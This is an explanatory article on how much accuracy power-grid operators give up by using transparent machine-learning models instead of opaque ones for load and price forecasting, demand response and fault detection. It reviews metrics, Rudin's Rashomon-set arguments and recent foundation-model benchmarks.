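# The accuracy cost of transparent models in smart grid forecasting, control and fault detection

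## Grid tasks, transparent models and how their cost is measured

An electricity grid has to keep generation equal to consumption at every moment without overloading any line or transformer. Engineers have long done this with physical equations and hand-set rules. More recently they have added machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past data. Ruan, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Review of Learning-Assisted Power System Optimization*, found that such methods featured in only a small share of papers on power system optimisation up to 2017, rising to 6.93% in 2018 and 8.61% in 2019.

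Transparent models are ones that people can read and check against what they know of the grid. Opaque models have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow, but they are often more accurate. The cost of transparency is the extra error, expense or failures that result from using the best available transparent model instead of the best opaque one on the same data. How much of this cost an operator can accept depends on the task, because an error in a forecast that staff review the afternoon before does different damage from an error in a device that has milliseconds to disconnect a line.

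### What grid operators use the models for

Forecasting covers demand (also called "load"), electricity prices, and the output of wind and solar plants. The main user is the transmission system operator (TSO), the company that runs the high-voltage grid of a country or region and balances its supply and demand. TSOs use load forecasts to decide which power stations should run in each hour of the next day. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* that local networks also need forecasts to manage congestion and schedule storage, as do individual customers who want to reduce their peak demand.

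Day-ahead load forecasting is slow by grid standards, and a person usually reviews the forecast before anyone acts on it. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) worked with MISO, the transmission system operator for parts of 15 US states, in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*. MISO judges its day-ahead forecasting by the forecast it makes at 2 PM for the 24 hours of the next day. Control-room staff then weigh the day's risks and correct the forecast for influences the model leaves out, sometimes under stress and with little time.

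Both traders and TSOs use price forecasts. In Norway's balancing market, the national TSO pays producers to raise or lower their output when actual power departs from the plan. The price of that service determines the imbalance cost, which a market participant pays for deviating from its schedule. *Exploring the Interpretability of Forecasting Models for Energy Balancing Market* (Våle, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict this market's prices eight hours ahead. Wind and solar forecasts also matter to both groups, since somebody has to replace wind power that fails to arrive. Rooftop panels complicate the demand forecast because the TSO observes only net load, meaning consumption minus local generation.

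On most days a forecast error costs money, because somebody has to buy or sell the difference at short notice. The consequences were worse during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Most short-term forecasts in the affected area underestimated peak demand, with a mean error just below 10%, according to *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact*, a summary from MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America. Some operators in the eastern United States had to cut off customers deliberately, and the federal energy regulator, FERC, linked the storm to outages for millions. Generator problems also contributed. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generators had broken down, failed to start or fallen below their rated output. A different type of model might not have helped much, because MRO attributes the underestimates to wrong weather forecasts,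 changes in consumer behaviour and the lack of any data on extreme cold over a holiday weekend, which would handicap any model.

In demand response and control, the output of the model is an action. ACER's *New network code on demand response will further advance the energy transition* (2025), from the EU agency of energy regulators, defines demand response as consumers intentionally changing their electricity use in response to a price or a financial incentive. Companies that sign up many customers usually make the commitments, and they have minutes to hours to deliver. At PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, they must cut load within 30 minutes of the order unless they qualify for an exception that allows one or two hours (O'Neill, *Load Management and PRD Performance*, 2023). During the same 2022 storm, the trade publication Utility Dive reported, providers told PJM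 that they could cut 4,336 MW on 23 December and 7,400 MW the next day, but they delivered 1,100 MW and 2,400 MW. Whatever method produced the estimates, overestimating this way leaves the operator planning around load cuts it will not get.

At the small end, software in a single home decides by itself. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, studied a controller that picks one of five power levels for a heat pump from the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest temperature the occupant will accept. A mistake means a cold room or a higher bill, but it still matters to the company, which is responsible for what its product does. Van Puyvelde and colleagues give this responsibility as the main reason energy firms have been slow to adopt opaque controllers. Ruan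 and colleagues had already raised a more serious worry, that trial-and-error controllers can make large errors in situations their training data did not cover.

Fault detection leaves no time for a person to intervene. A protective relay has to recognise a short circuit from currents and voltages and signal a circuit breaker to open, which engineers call a trip. The detectors in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) examine the latest 20 milliseconds of measurements and give a new verdict every 2.5 milliseconds. An unnecessary trip can disconnect healthy equipment, and a missed trip lets the fault persist.

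Security assessment belongs with fault detection because it also sorts grid conditions into safe and unsafe, but it considers faults that have not happened yet. The TSO takes a list of possible failures, such as the loss of a line, and works out whether the grid would stay within its limits after each. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires every TSO in the EU to do this at least every 15 minutes and to prepare countermeasures where limits are at risk. The simulation is slow, and machine learning can replace part of it. A false alarm leads the TSO to pay power stations to change their output unnecessarily. After a false all-clear, staff take no precautions, and nobody discovers the mistake unless the failure occurs.

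### Transparent in form and readable in practice

A transparent model is one whose own structure shows how each input changes the output. Such models are also called interpretable or glass-box, and opaque models are called black-box. Five families of model account for nearly all the comparisons in this field.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve, so a person can plot the effect of an input such as temperature across its whole range. A decision tree reaches its answer through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves out of small decision trees. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before it. A neural network passes the inputs through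 layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, with weights that training adjusts. By convention, linear models, GAMs and decision trees are transparent, and gradient boosting and neural networks are opaque. The distinction depends partly on size. A person can follow one small tree, but the boosted model in Oelhaf and colleagues' study may contain 300 trees with up to 31 end points each, and every prediction depends on all of them.

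After-the-fact explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, approximate why an opaque model gave a particular output. The model itself remains opaque, and the explanation can be wrong about it. Garouani (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes the same distinction and criticizes researchers for concentrating on explaining opaque models when they could have built interpretable ones. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) describes both explanation and interpretability through model structure as largely unexplored in the literature on power system protection.

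A model can also meet the definition of transparency and still be impossible to interpret in practice. The linear model in Hertel and colleagues' benchmark forecasts the next 96 hours of load, and for the dataset of individual customers it has 940,128 weights. The Transformer in the same comparison, an opaque neural network, has 279,361. The linear model has 9,793 weights for each hour it forecasts, many of them attached to load readings one hour apart. Neighbouring readings are nearly equal, so a large positive weight on one can cancel a large negative weight on the next, and a reader can learn little from either. The model remains transparent only in the formal sense that each input has a constant effect that somebody could look up.

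At the other extreme, *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) presents home energy controllers as decision trees with zero to four splits after pruning, few enough for a householder to trace each branch. Trees become harder to trace as they grow, and a full tree roughly doubles in size with every level. Van Puyvelde and colleagues tried trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes and assumed that trees with fewer nodes are easier to read. This is a sensible assumption, but they did not test it on readers.

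Triebe and colleagues list what an operator needs before adjusting a forecast with confidence: a simple model, a clear account of how the inputs produced the forecast in the situation at hand, and a measure of its uncertainty. Transparency alone does not provide the uncertainty measure. Their model is a GAM that adds up a trend, seasonal patterns, holidays, the temperature forecast and recent load, but small neural networks compute the temperature and recent-load parts. An operator can see how many megawatts recent load contributed to the forecast, but not how the previous 15 days of readings produced that number. This partial transparency may well be enough for a control room.

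### Measuring the error

Forecasters mostly use two measures. With e for the difference between forecast and actual value, and n forecasts:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

The mean absolute error (MAE) weights every megawatt of error equally, while the root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight. Suppose one model is wrong by 2 MW in each of four hours, and another is exactly right for three hours and wrong by 8 MW in the fourth. Both have an MAE of 2 MW, but their RMSEs are 2 MW and 4 MW. RMSE is more useful to an operator worried about a single bad hour, and it can reverse a ranking based on MAE.

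To compare grids of different sizes, researchers divide the error by the average load, or by the error of a naive forecast that repeats an earlier value. The error also depends on which load figure counts as the actual value, because TSOs publish a provisional figure and later a settled one. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports a mean difference between the two of 0.6% in Hungary and 9.4% in Italy. Where the difference is as large as Italy's, a gap of one or two percent between models means little.

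Studies of fault detection usually report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × detected faults / (2 × detected faults + missed faults + false alarms)

The formula gives missed faults and false alarms equal weight, although protection engineers do not. Out of 100 faults, a detector that misses 10 and raises no false alarms scores 0.95, as does one that catches all 100 but raises 11 false alarms. Other summary scores have the same problem. Oelhaf and colleagues compared logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) with gradient-boosted trees on AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fault above a random normal moment. Both scored above 0.999. With false trips held to about one in a thousand, the logistic regression missed 1.99% of the time windows in which a fault had fully developed, and the boosted trees missed 0.007%. The logistic regression's miss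 rate was about 280 times higher, a difference barely visible in the AUC scores.

### Putting a number on the cost

Given an error for the best transparent model and one for the best opaque model, the simplest statement of the cost is the relative gap:

relative gap = (E_transparent − E_opaque) / E_opaque

It shows how much larger the error becomes, but it contains no information about how hard the task is. For that one needs the error of a naive forecast as well, and the question becomes how much of the improvement over the naive forecast the transparent model gives up:

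share given up = (E_transparent − E_opaque) / (E_naive − E_opaque)

In an invented example, the naive forecast has an error of 10, the transparent model 6 and the opaque model 5. The relative gap is 20%, because the transparent model's error is 1/5 higher than the opaque model's. The share given up is also 20%, because the transparent model loses 1 of the 5 by which the opaque model improves on the naive forecast. If the naive forecast's error were 7, the relative gap would still be 20%, but the transparent model would lose 1 of an improvement of only 2, so the share given up would be 50%. The two figures are equal only when the opaque model halves the naive error. When machine learning improves little on the naive forecast, a modest relative gap can cancel most of that improvement.

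On real data, the relative gap and the share given up can both take extreme or negative values. For the price of extra power in one Norwegian zone (NO3), Våle and colleagues report an MAE of 7.79 for the naive forecast, 4.96 for gradient boosting and 10.34 for the EBM. The relative gap is 109%, and the share given up is 190% because the EBM is less accurate than the naive forecast. By RMSE, the same forecasts give a relative gap of only 10%, but the share given up is still 96%. In the neighbouring zone NO1, the EBM beats gradient boosting, and the relative gap by MAE is minus 24%. For downward regulation in NO4, the naive forecast beats both models, so the denominator of the share given up is negative and the share cannot be interpreted.

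F1 rises as performance improves, so it needs converting to 1 − F1 before it goes into either formula. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Fault Detection* (2026), a single decision tree reached an F1 of 0.96 at detecting faults, and the best models reached 0.99. The gap can correctly be reported either as a loss of 0.03 in F1 or as a fourfold increase in 1 − F1, from 0.01 to 0.04.

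These figures are useful only if the models were compared fairly, which first requires giving them the same inputs. When Hertel and colleagues removed the weather and calendar data from their Transformer's inputs, its error rose on all three of their datasets. A study that gives such data to only one model mostly measures the value of a weather forecast. Pretraining can make a comparison unfair in a subtler way. Chronos-2, a neural network pretrained on many time series, performed best on the customer-level dataset in the same benchmark, but its pretraining data had included the training portion of that dataset.

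Tuning effort also matters, because most models have settings that researchers must choose by trial. Hertel and colleagues allowed 100 trials for each model they trained, which is good practice, but equal trials do not guarantee equally good settings. Their flexible Transformer variant includes the standard Transformer as a special case, yet it performed slightly worse on every dataset because 100 trials were too few to search its larger set of options well.

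The models being compared also need to be strong, and in published studies they often aren't. Hertel and colleagues trained only one transparent model, the linear one, and no GAM or EBM. The accuracy gap between the linear model and the Transformer is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy lost to transparency on their data, since a better transparent model could only narrow the gap. Triebe and colleagues compared their GAM with gradient boosting and some older methods but not with a large neural network, so if their GAM wins, that shows only that it beats those methods.

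## The case that transparency costs little

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model need not be complicated to be accurate, contrary to a common assumption in machine learning. This holds at least for structured data whose inputs mean something to a person, such as a temperature, an age or a holiday flag. On such data, she writes, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules, provided the inputs are properly prepared. Changing the settings of one algorithm can affect the result more than switching to another.

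Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws some of her evidence from an electricity grid. Her team tried to predict failures in New York City, including manhole fires and explosions, from dispatchers' typed trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1%. Boosting gave no improvement over logistic regression, as Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find problems in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, though Rudin does not quantify the gain.

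This is a good reason to build a readable model first, but a weaker reason to deploy one, because a team that has cleaned its data can train an opaque model on the clean data too. Rudin answers that the most accurate models at the end of the New York project were still sparse, with few inputs, each meaningful. But that is one project with extremely noisy records, and its result may not hold for a TSO with years of accurate hourly load readings.

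Rudin also objects to after-the-fact explanations. An explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it, so any real explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. An explanation can also match the model's outputs using inputs the model does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could give race a weight even if COMPAS never used it. The same mistake is easy to make with grid data, because temperature, season, sunshine and hour of the day are correlated. Explanations are also difficult to check. According to *Metamorphic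 Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), the established tests typically need synthetic data, known true answers or a single model to examine.

Another of her points applies to control rooms. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who does not know this cannot adjust the score sensibly. MISO staff likewise need to know what a load forecasting model already includes when they correct its forecast for influences it omits, or they will count some influences twice.

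Rudin has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs an opaque model, though she does not claim that such models are never necessary. She proposes forbidding them for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even this reporting rule would help with the weak comparisons common in grid research.

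### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin and her collaborators also have a theoretical explanation for why simple models keep up. Many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

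R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + θ

L is the error on the training data, f_best is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the tolerance. If L is the share of wrong answers and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within one percentage point of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F.

If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains one simple enough to read. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 500 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one good model, since the chance of including none is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If only one of the 100,000 is good, the chance falls to 0.5%.

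In practice, simple models are not a random sample, so the more general theorem requires other conditions. A small change in a model must cause only a small change in its error, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. If the Rashomon set is also large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, it is certain to contain several simple ones. The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which in effect assumes that the simple class can closely imitate the complex one. That is plausible for smooth effects of temperature and doubtful where the outcome depends on four measurements in combination.

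Noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs do not explain, makes the set of good models large in practice. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so models that fit the training data well do worse on new data. An analyst who notices this in validation tests switches to a simpler class of models, for example by allowing only shallower trees. A larger fraction of the models in that class are good, and one of them may be simpler still.

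The authors proved some of these steps and supported others by experiment. For yes-or-no predictions scored by the share that are wrong, they proved that randomly flipping labels makes the error more variable. They also proved, under assumptions they consider typical, that the Rashomon ratio is larger for shallower decision trees. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in experiments on 12 datasets, the number of good small trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and a larger set of good models rests mostly on such experiments.

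The support is weaker for forecasting, which is a regression task. The main proof for regression concerns ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and it adds the noise to the inputs instead of the outcome. Semenova and colleagues also warn that with some other measures of classification error, a single outlier could determine which models count as good. Squared error could cause a similar problem for electricity prices, where a few spikes can dominate the total.

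Nobody can verify the conditions in full, because some of them concern errors on future data. Researchers can list every good model only for fairly simple classes such as rule lists and small trees, and *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that the methods for rule-based models scale poorly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers an easier check, which is to run several very different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. The result depends on the metric, though. The relay detectors that Oelhaf and colleagues tested had nearly equal AUC but differed widely in missed faults. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, concedes that it is easy to construct cases with extremely small Rashomon sets, although most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones.

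When many models are about equally accurate, reading one of them also teaches us less. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set. A nearly equally accurate model can give the same input the opposite effect. This problem applies to transparent models as well as to after-the-fact explanations. A transparent model's temperature curve shows exactly how the model uses temperature, but customers may respond to the cold differently. Rudin sees having many models as an advantage, because engineers can choose the one that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy.

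### How additive models make a forecast

Much of the dispute depends on which models count as simple. Breiman believed that simplicity reduced accuracy, and Rudin thinks this was because he was considering only linear models and the decision trees that 1980s computers could build. In a region that heats in winter and cools in summer, electricity demand follows a U-shaped curve as temperature rises. A GAM can fit that curve, but a linear model can't, because it has to give every extra degree the same effect on demand.

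The explainable boosting machine extends the GAM with a few terms that depend on two inputs at once. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs. The function g depends on the task. In an ordinary demand forecast, it leaves E[y] unchanged, so the prediction is the sum on the right. In fault detection, it converts a probability into a score that can take any value.

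Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) describe the training in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*. The algorithm first divides each input into bins with roughly equal amounts of data, and every curve starts flat at zero. It then grows a small decision tree that may use only the first input, say temperature, to predict the remaining error. Suppose that in the coldest bins demand averages 3,000 MW above the current forecast. The tree's correction there would be 3,000 MW, but the algorithm multiplies it by a low learning rate such as 0.01, so the temperature curve rises by only 30 MW. Next it grows a tree on the second input, say the hour, to predict the error that is left. After the last input it returns to the first, and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

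Because each step is so small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. If cold hours are often also evening hours, the model attributes the effect to both temperature and hour, whereas with large steps it would attribute nearly all of it to whichever input came first. The model stays readable because each tree uses only one input. The thousands of trees that use only temperature add up to a single temperature curve that can be plotted, while ordinary gradient boosting mixes inputs within a tree and so produces no comparable curve.

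A procedure called FAST picks out the most important pairs of inputs, and the model shows each pair as a heatmap. It is practical to keep only a few, since 10 inputs form 45 possible pairs and 50 inputs form 1,225. The algorithm also trains on several random resamples of the data and averages the results, which makes the curves more stable.

The model predicts by looking up one value per term and adding the values. The invented numbers below are for a region at 6 PM on a public holiday, when the temperature is −5 °C.

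| Term | Contribution (MW) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 30,000 |
| Temperature, −5 °C | +3,200 |
| Hour, 6 PM | +2,400 |
| Holiday, yes | −1,800 |
| Hour and holiday together | +500 |
| **Forecast** | **34,300** |

The holiday term reflects closed offices and factories. The pair term corrects it for the evening, when people are at home cooking and a holiday lowers demand by less than it does at midday. If the weather service raises its forecast to −2 °C, the temperature term drops from +3,200 MW to +2,500 MW, and the demand forecast falls by the same 700 MW to 33,600 MW. An operator can do this by hand, and unlike a SHAP or LIME explanation, the breakdown is the model's actual calculation.

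An engineer can also see where the model is likely to fail. If the coldest bin in the training data ends at −12 °C, the model treats −20 °C the same as −12 °C. Someone reading the plot before a winter storm would notice this and could raise the forecast. The additive form cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs together, such as extreme cold on a holiday evening. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that an expert may be unable to justify an EBM's explanations from domain knowledge, even when the model is accurate.

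The developers' own tests gave mixed results on accuracy. In 2019, Nori and colleagues compared EBMs with XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests on five classification datasets. The EBM had a clearly higher AUC than XGBoost on 303 heart patients (0.916 against 0.870) and a slightly lower one on 284,807 credit card records (0.975 against 0.981). All the models ran with default settings, so this is weak evidence. In the 2021 paper, which used four classification and four regression datasets, LightGBM beat the EBM in more than half of the experiments. The EBM's results on Norwegian balancing prices were similarly uneven.

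### Comparing transparent methods with each other

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far, testing 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Of these, 137 were regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, and 79 were classification tasks with two possible answers. They tuned each method separately on each dataset, with up to 50 trials, and repeated the procedure on four splits of the data. They scored regression by R², the share of the variation that a model explains, and classification by F1.

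In regression, the EBM ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula; a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks; and polynomial regression with a penalty that removes unneeded terms. Plain linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction ranked lowest. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant in a direct comparison of scores instead of ranks.

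They also tested the models on a quarter of the outcome range excluded from the training data, such as the highest values, which is a little like forecasting a record peak. The EBM, symbolic regression and the neural GAM still ranked highest, while decision trees and polynomial regression did relatively worse.

The methods showed no such order in classification. The EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) did poorly, and the other methods' results overlapped. An attempt to predict the best method from a dataset's properties, such as its size and the overlap between classes, worked reasonably well for regression but failed for classification.

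For the grid, these results are mostly useful for judging other people's comparisons. Load and price forecasting are regression tasks, so a study whose only transparent model is linear is probably using one from the benchmark's bottom group and will overstate the accuracy lost to transparency. No transparent method is a safe default for fault detection and security assessment, so a fair study has to try several. The benchmark doesn't measure the lost accuracy itself, because Billa and colleagues included no opaque models. They instead cite work by Kruschel and colleagues on GAMs as strong evidence against the trade-off. The benchmark's main tests also drew training and test data from the same distribution, whereas a load forecaster always trains on past data and predicts a future in which conditions may have changed.

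The more accurate transparent methods took 10 to 100 times as much computing as the simple ones. Searching for the best possible small tree took about 100 times as long as growing an ordinary tree, and it produced much smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy. The paper calls the extra computing an "interpretability tax". Each final training run was capped at 300 seconds on one processor core, so the added time hardly matters to a transmission system operator that retrains one model overnight.

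### Waveforms and thousands of series

One objection is that much grid data does not consist of meaningful inputs in a table. A relay receives a stream of current and voltage samples, and no single sample means much. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance for images and sound, where the inputs are raw pixels or sound files. In her 2025 paper, she says this depends on whether a problem is noisy. A photo of a chair always shows a chair, so no randomness limits what a complex model can learn, and neural networks perform best. Fault detection is similar, since a line either has a fault or does not. Rudin's theory therefore implies that transparent models could be much less accurate at detecting faults from raw waveforms.

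Defenders of transparent models point out that engineers can turn the waveform into meaningful quantities, such as the size of the current or the apparent impedance of the line, and use those as inputs to a readable model. This takes expert work and may discard information that a neural network would have used. Rudin admits that interpretable models can take a lot of effort and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who can do it. She argues that in high-stakes decisions the effort is worth making to avoid a flawed model.

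Neural networks can also be made easier to interpret. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples, identifying a bird, for instance, by how closely its head or wing resembles a typical one. She reports that these have so far been about as accurate as the opaque networks her colleagues built them from. A relay could in principle compare a waveform with recorded faults in the same way.

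Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand (2026), in *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models*, use several simple models, each valid only near a chosen point, where a single model would have to be very complex. The regions can overlap, and the user would decide what to do where the models disagree. This may suit a day-ahead forecast, which staff review anyway, but a relay has to act without a user's input.

Forecasting thousands of separate series raises a different difficulty, because the inputs are meaningful but there are too many models to read. A company that forecasts load at 10,000 substations and uses five minutes of computing on each would need 833 processor hours for every retraining, which it can buy. Getting engineers to read 10,000 temperature curves is harder, and Rudin's argument from New York depends on somebody reading them. The company could fit a single GAM to many similar substations,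 with a separate baseline for each. That would leave far fewer curves to read, but it assumes that customers around all of those substations respond to the weather in the same way.

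## The case for opaque models checked by other means

The practical argument for opaque models is that a company with 10,000 substations could run one pretrained neural network on all of them instead of fitting and reading thousands of temperature curves. Defenders of these models also argue that they find patterns nobody specified, and that an operator can trust a model it cannot read if it tests the model on past data, monitors it in use and proves limits on its output.

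Pesenti and O'Sullivan (2025), in *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI*, looked for patterns in networks that forecast day-ahead prices in five markets. In the French network, a higher load forecast for the hours before 5 AM lowered the predicted prices for the rest of the day, while a higher forecast for later hours raised them. Few engineers would have written that rule by hand. It may not reflect how the French market works, though, because load at 4 AM and load at 8 AM are correlated and their effects can partly cancel out. Pesenti and O'Sullivan also examined the networks on their training data.

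A more convincing example comes from the Karlsruhe group that ran the load benchmark across grid levels. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tests the pretrained network Chronos-2 on the load of TransnetBW, a German transmission system operator. Demand was low on Thursday 1 May 2025, a public holiday. In the forecast for 2 May, the holiday flag raised the predicted load, countering the effect of the previous day's low reading. An EBM could represent this too, because only two inputs interact. An opaque model has a clearer advantage where three or more inputs interact, or where nobody knows which past hours matter.

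### Forecasting without training on the series

Chronos-2 is a time-series foundation model, a large neural network pretrained on many series from different fields. During pretraining, developers typically hide parts of each series and adjust the network's weights until it fills the gaps well. The network can then forecast a new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting).

To forecast load at a new substation, the user supplies its recent readings, called the context. Three weeks of readings at 15-minute intervals come to about 2,000 values. The network cuts them into patches of, say, 32 values and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then combine information across patches, so last Tuesday morning's load can affect the forecast for next Tuesday morning. For each future interval the network gives a range of possible values, and the middle one usually serves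 as the forecast.

Some of these models also accept covariates, such as past temperatures and the weather forecast for the hours ahead. If load rose on cold days in the past data, the network can raise its load forecast when cold weather is expected. TabPFN-TS, another pretrained network, treats each time step as a row in a table, with columns for the calendar, weather and load, and predicts the load in future rows.

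On the TransnetBW data, the temperature, sunshine and holiday covariates cut Chronos-2's mean absolute error from 214.0 MW to 156.2 MW. A Transformer that Hertel and colleagues trained on 8.75 years of the TSO's own data reached 150.2 MW, and the same Transformer trained on one year of data reached 213.4 MW. A simple rule that repeats the load of the last comparable day had an error of 325.9 MW. Chronos-2 therefore achieved about 97% of the best Transformer's improvement over the simple rule, without any training on TransnetBW's load. All the models received reconstructed historical weather instead of real forecasts, so their errors in operation would be higher.

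Training the Transformer took less than 20 minutes, so a single TSO saves little computing by skipping the training. The savings matter more to a company with many series, or with new sites that have only a few weeks of data. A pretrained model might also need less upkeep, because it can take in changes in consumption through its context, without retraining. This is plausible but largely untested.

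### The FETS benchmark

The broadest test of these models on energy data is *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), which uses 54 datasets in nine categories, from national load to electric car charging. It compares six foundation models with XGBoost and random forests (which average many decision trees), for forecast horizons of one to three days and three context lengths. With 35 test windows per series, this made 17,010 experiments for each model.

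The setup was fairly favorable to the tree models. Both trained on the full history before the test period, and automated searches chose their inputs and settings, while the zero-shot foundation models received only the context and the covariates. The weather covariates were forecasts that would have been available at the time, which made this test more realistic than the TransnetBW one.

The error measure was RMSE divided by the average size of the series, so 0.05 means a typical error of roughly 5%. Chronos-2 with covariates had the lowest overall median, 0.472, just below the 0.474 of TiRex-2, a pretrained network of a different design. The table compares Chronos-2 with two versions of XGBoost. The step-by-step version uses each prediction as an input for the next, and the all-at-once version predicts the whole horizon together.

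| Category | Chronos-2 with covariates | XGBoost, step by step | XGBoost, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| National and industrial load | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| Wind and solar | 0.347 | 0.508 | 0.596 |
| Market prices | 0.308 | 0.462 | 0.465 |
| Household load | 0.791 | 0.985 | 0.783 |
| Balancing services | 2.45 | 3.71 | 2.55 |
| **All 54 datasets** | **0.472** | **0.611** | **0.644** |

XGBoost did as well as the foundation model for household load. For balancing services, such as reserve power that a transmission system operator calls on at short notice, every model's typical error was more than twice the average size of the series. Covariates helped most with wind and solar, where Chronos-2 scored 0.562 without them, and hardly mattered for national and industrial load.

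Pretraining on the test data could have produced such results, as may have happened with Chronos-2 on the customer-level data in the load benchmark across grid levels. Obermeier and colleagues found none of their datasets in the pretraining sources the developers had disclosed. The foundation models also still led when the comparison was repeated on the datasets least likely to have leaked, with Chronos-2 at 0.38 and XGBoost at 0.46. The design could have hurt the tree models, however, because the search for their settings used at most 5,000 time steps (about 52 days at 15-minute intervals) and the test period for each series lasted only about 47 days.

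In FETS, XGBoost's overall median error was 29% higher than Chronos-2's. Both models are opaque, and FETS included no linear model, GAM or single decision tree, so it does not measure the accuracy lost by choosing a transparent model. The result still matters because much of the evidence that this loss is small comes from comparing transparent models with boosted trees. If foundation models are now substantially more accurate than boosted trees, an EBM that matches XGBoost could still be well behind the best opaque model.

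### The ERCOT benchmark

Za'ter and Hodge reached a much less favourable verdict in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (April 2026). They used five-minute data for 2017 and 2018 from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. The load figures are measured, but the wind and solar "actuals" are calculated from weather records. They compared five foundation models with three Transformers that they trained from scratch on the Texas data, and with two older types of neural network.

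The table gives mean absolute error for day-ahead forecasts as a percentage of each series' peak. TimesFM was the most accurate foundation model without further training. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) is one of the Transformers trained from scratch, and the LSTM is an older network that processes a series one step at a time. None of the models in the table received weather data.

| Model | Solar | Wind | Load |
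|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, no training on Texas data | 9.25 | 8.73 | 7.77 |
| TimesFM, after further training on 2017 data | 3.71 | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| TFT, trained from scratch on 2017 data | 3.91 | 4.08 | 3.18 |
| LSTM, trained from scratch on 2017 data | 6.71 | 6.85 | 3.76 |

Za'ter and Hodge judged the models' errors before fine-tuning far too high for grid operations. Fine-tuning on local data removed most of the problem, and foundation models needed less of that data. With 20% of the training data, TimesFM's load forecasting error was 5.11%, compared with 6.81% for TFT and 9.15% for the LSTM.

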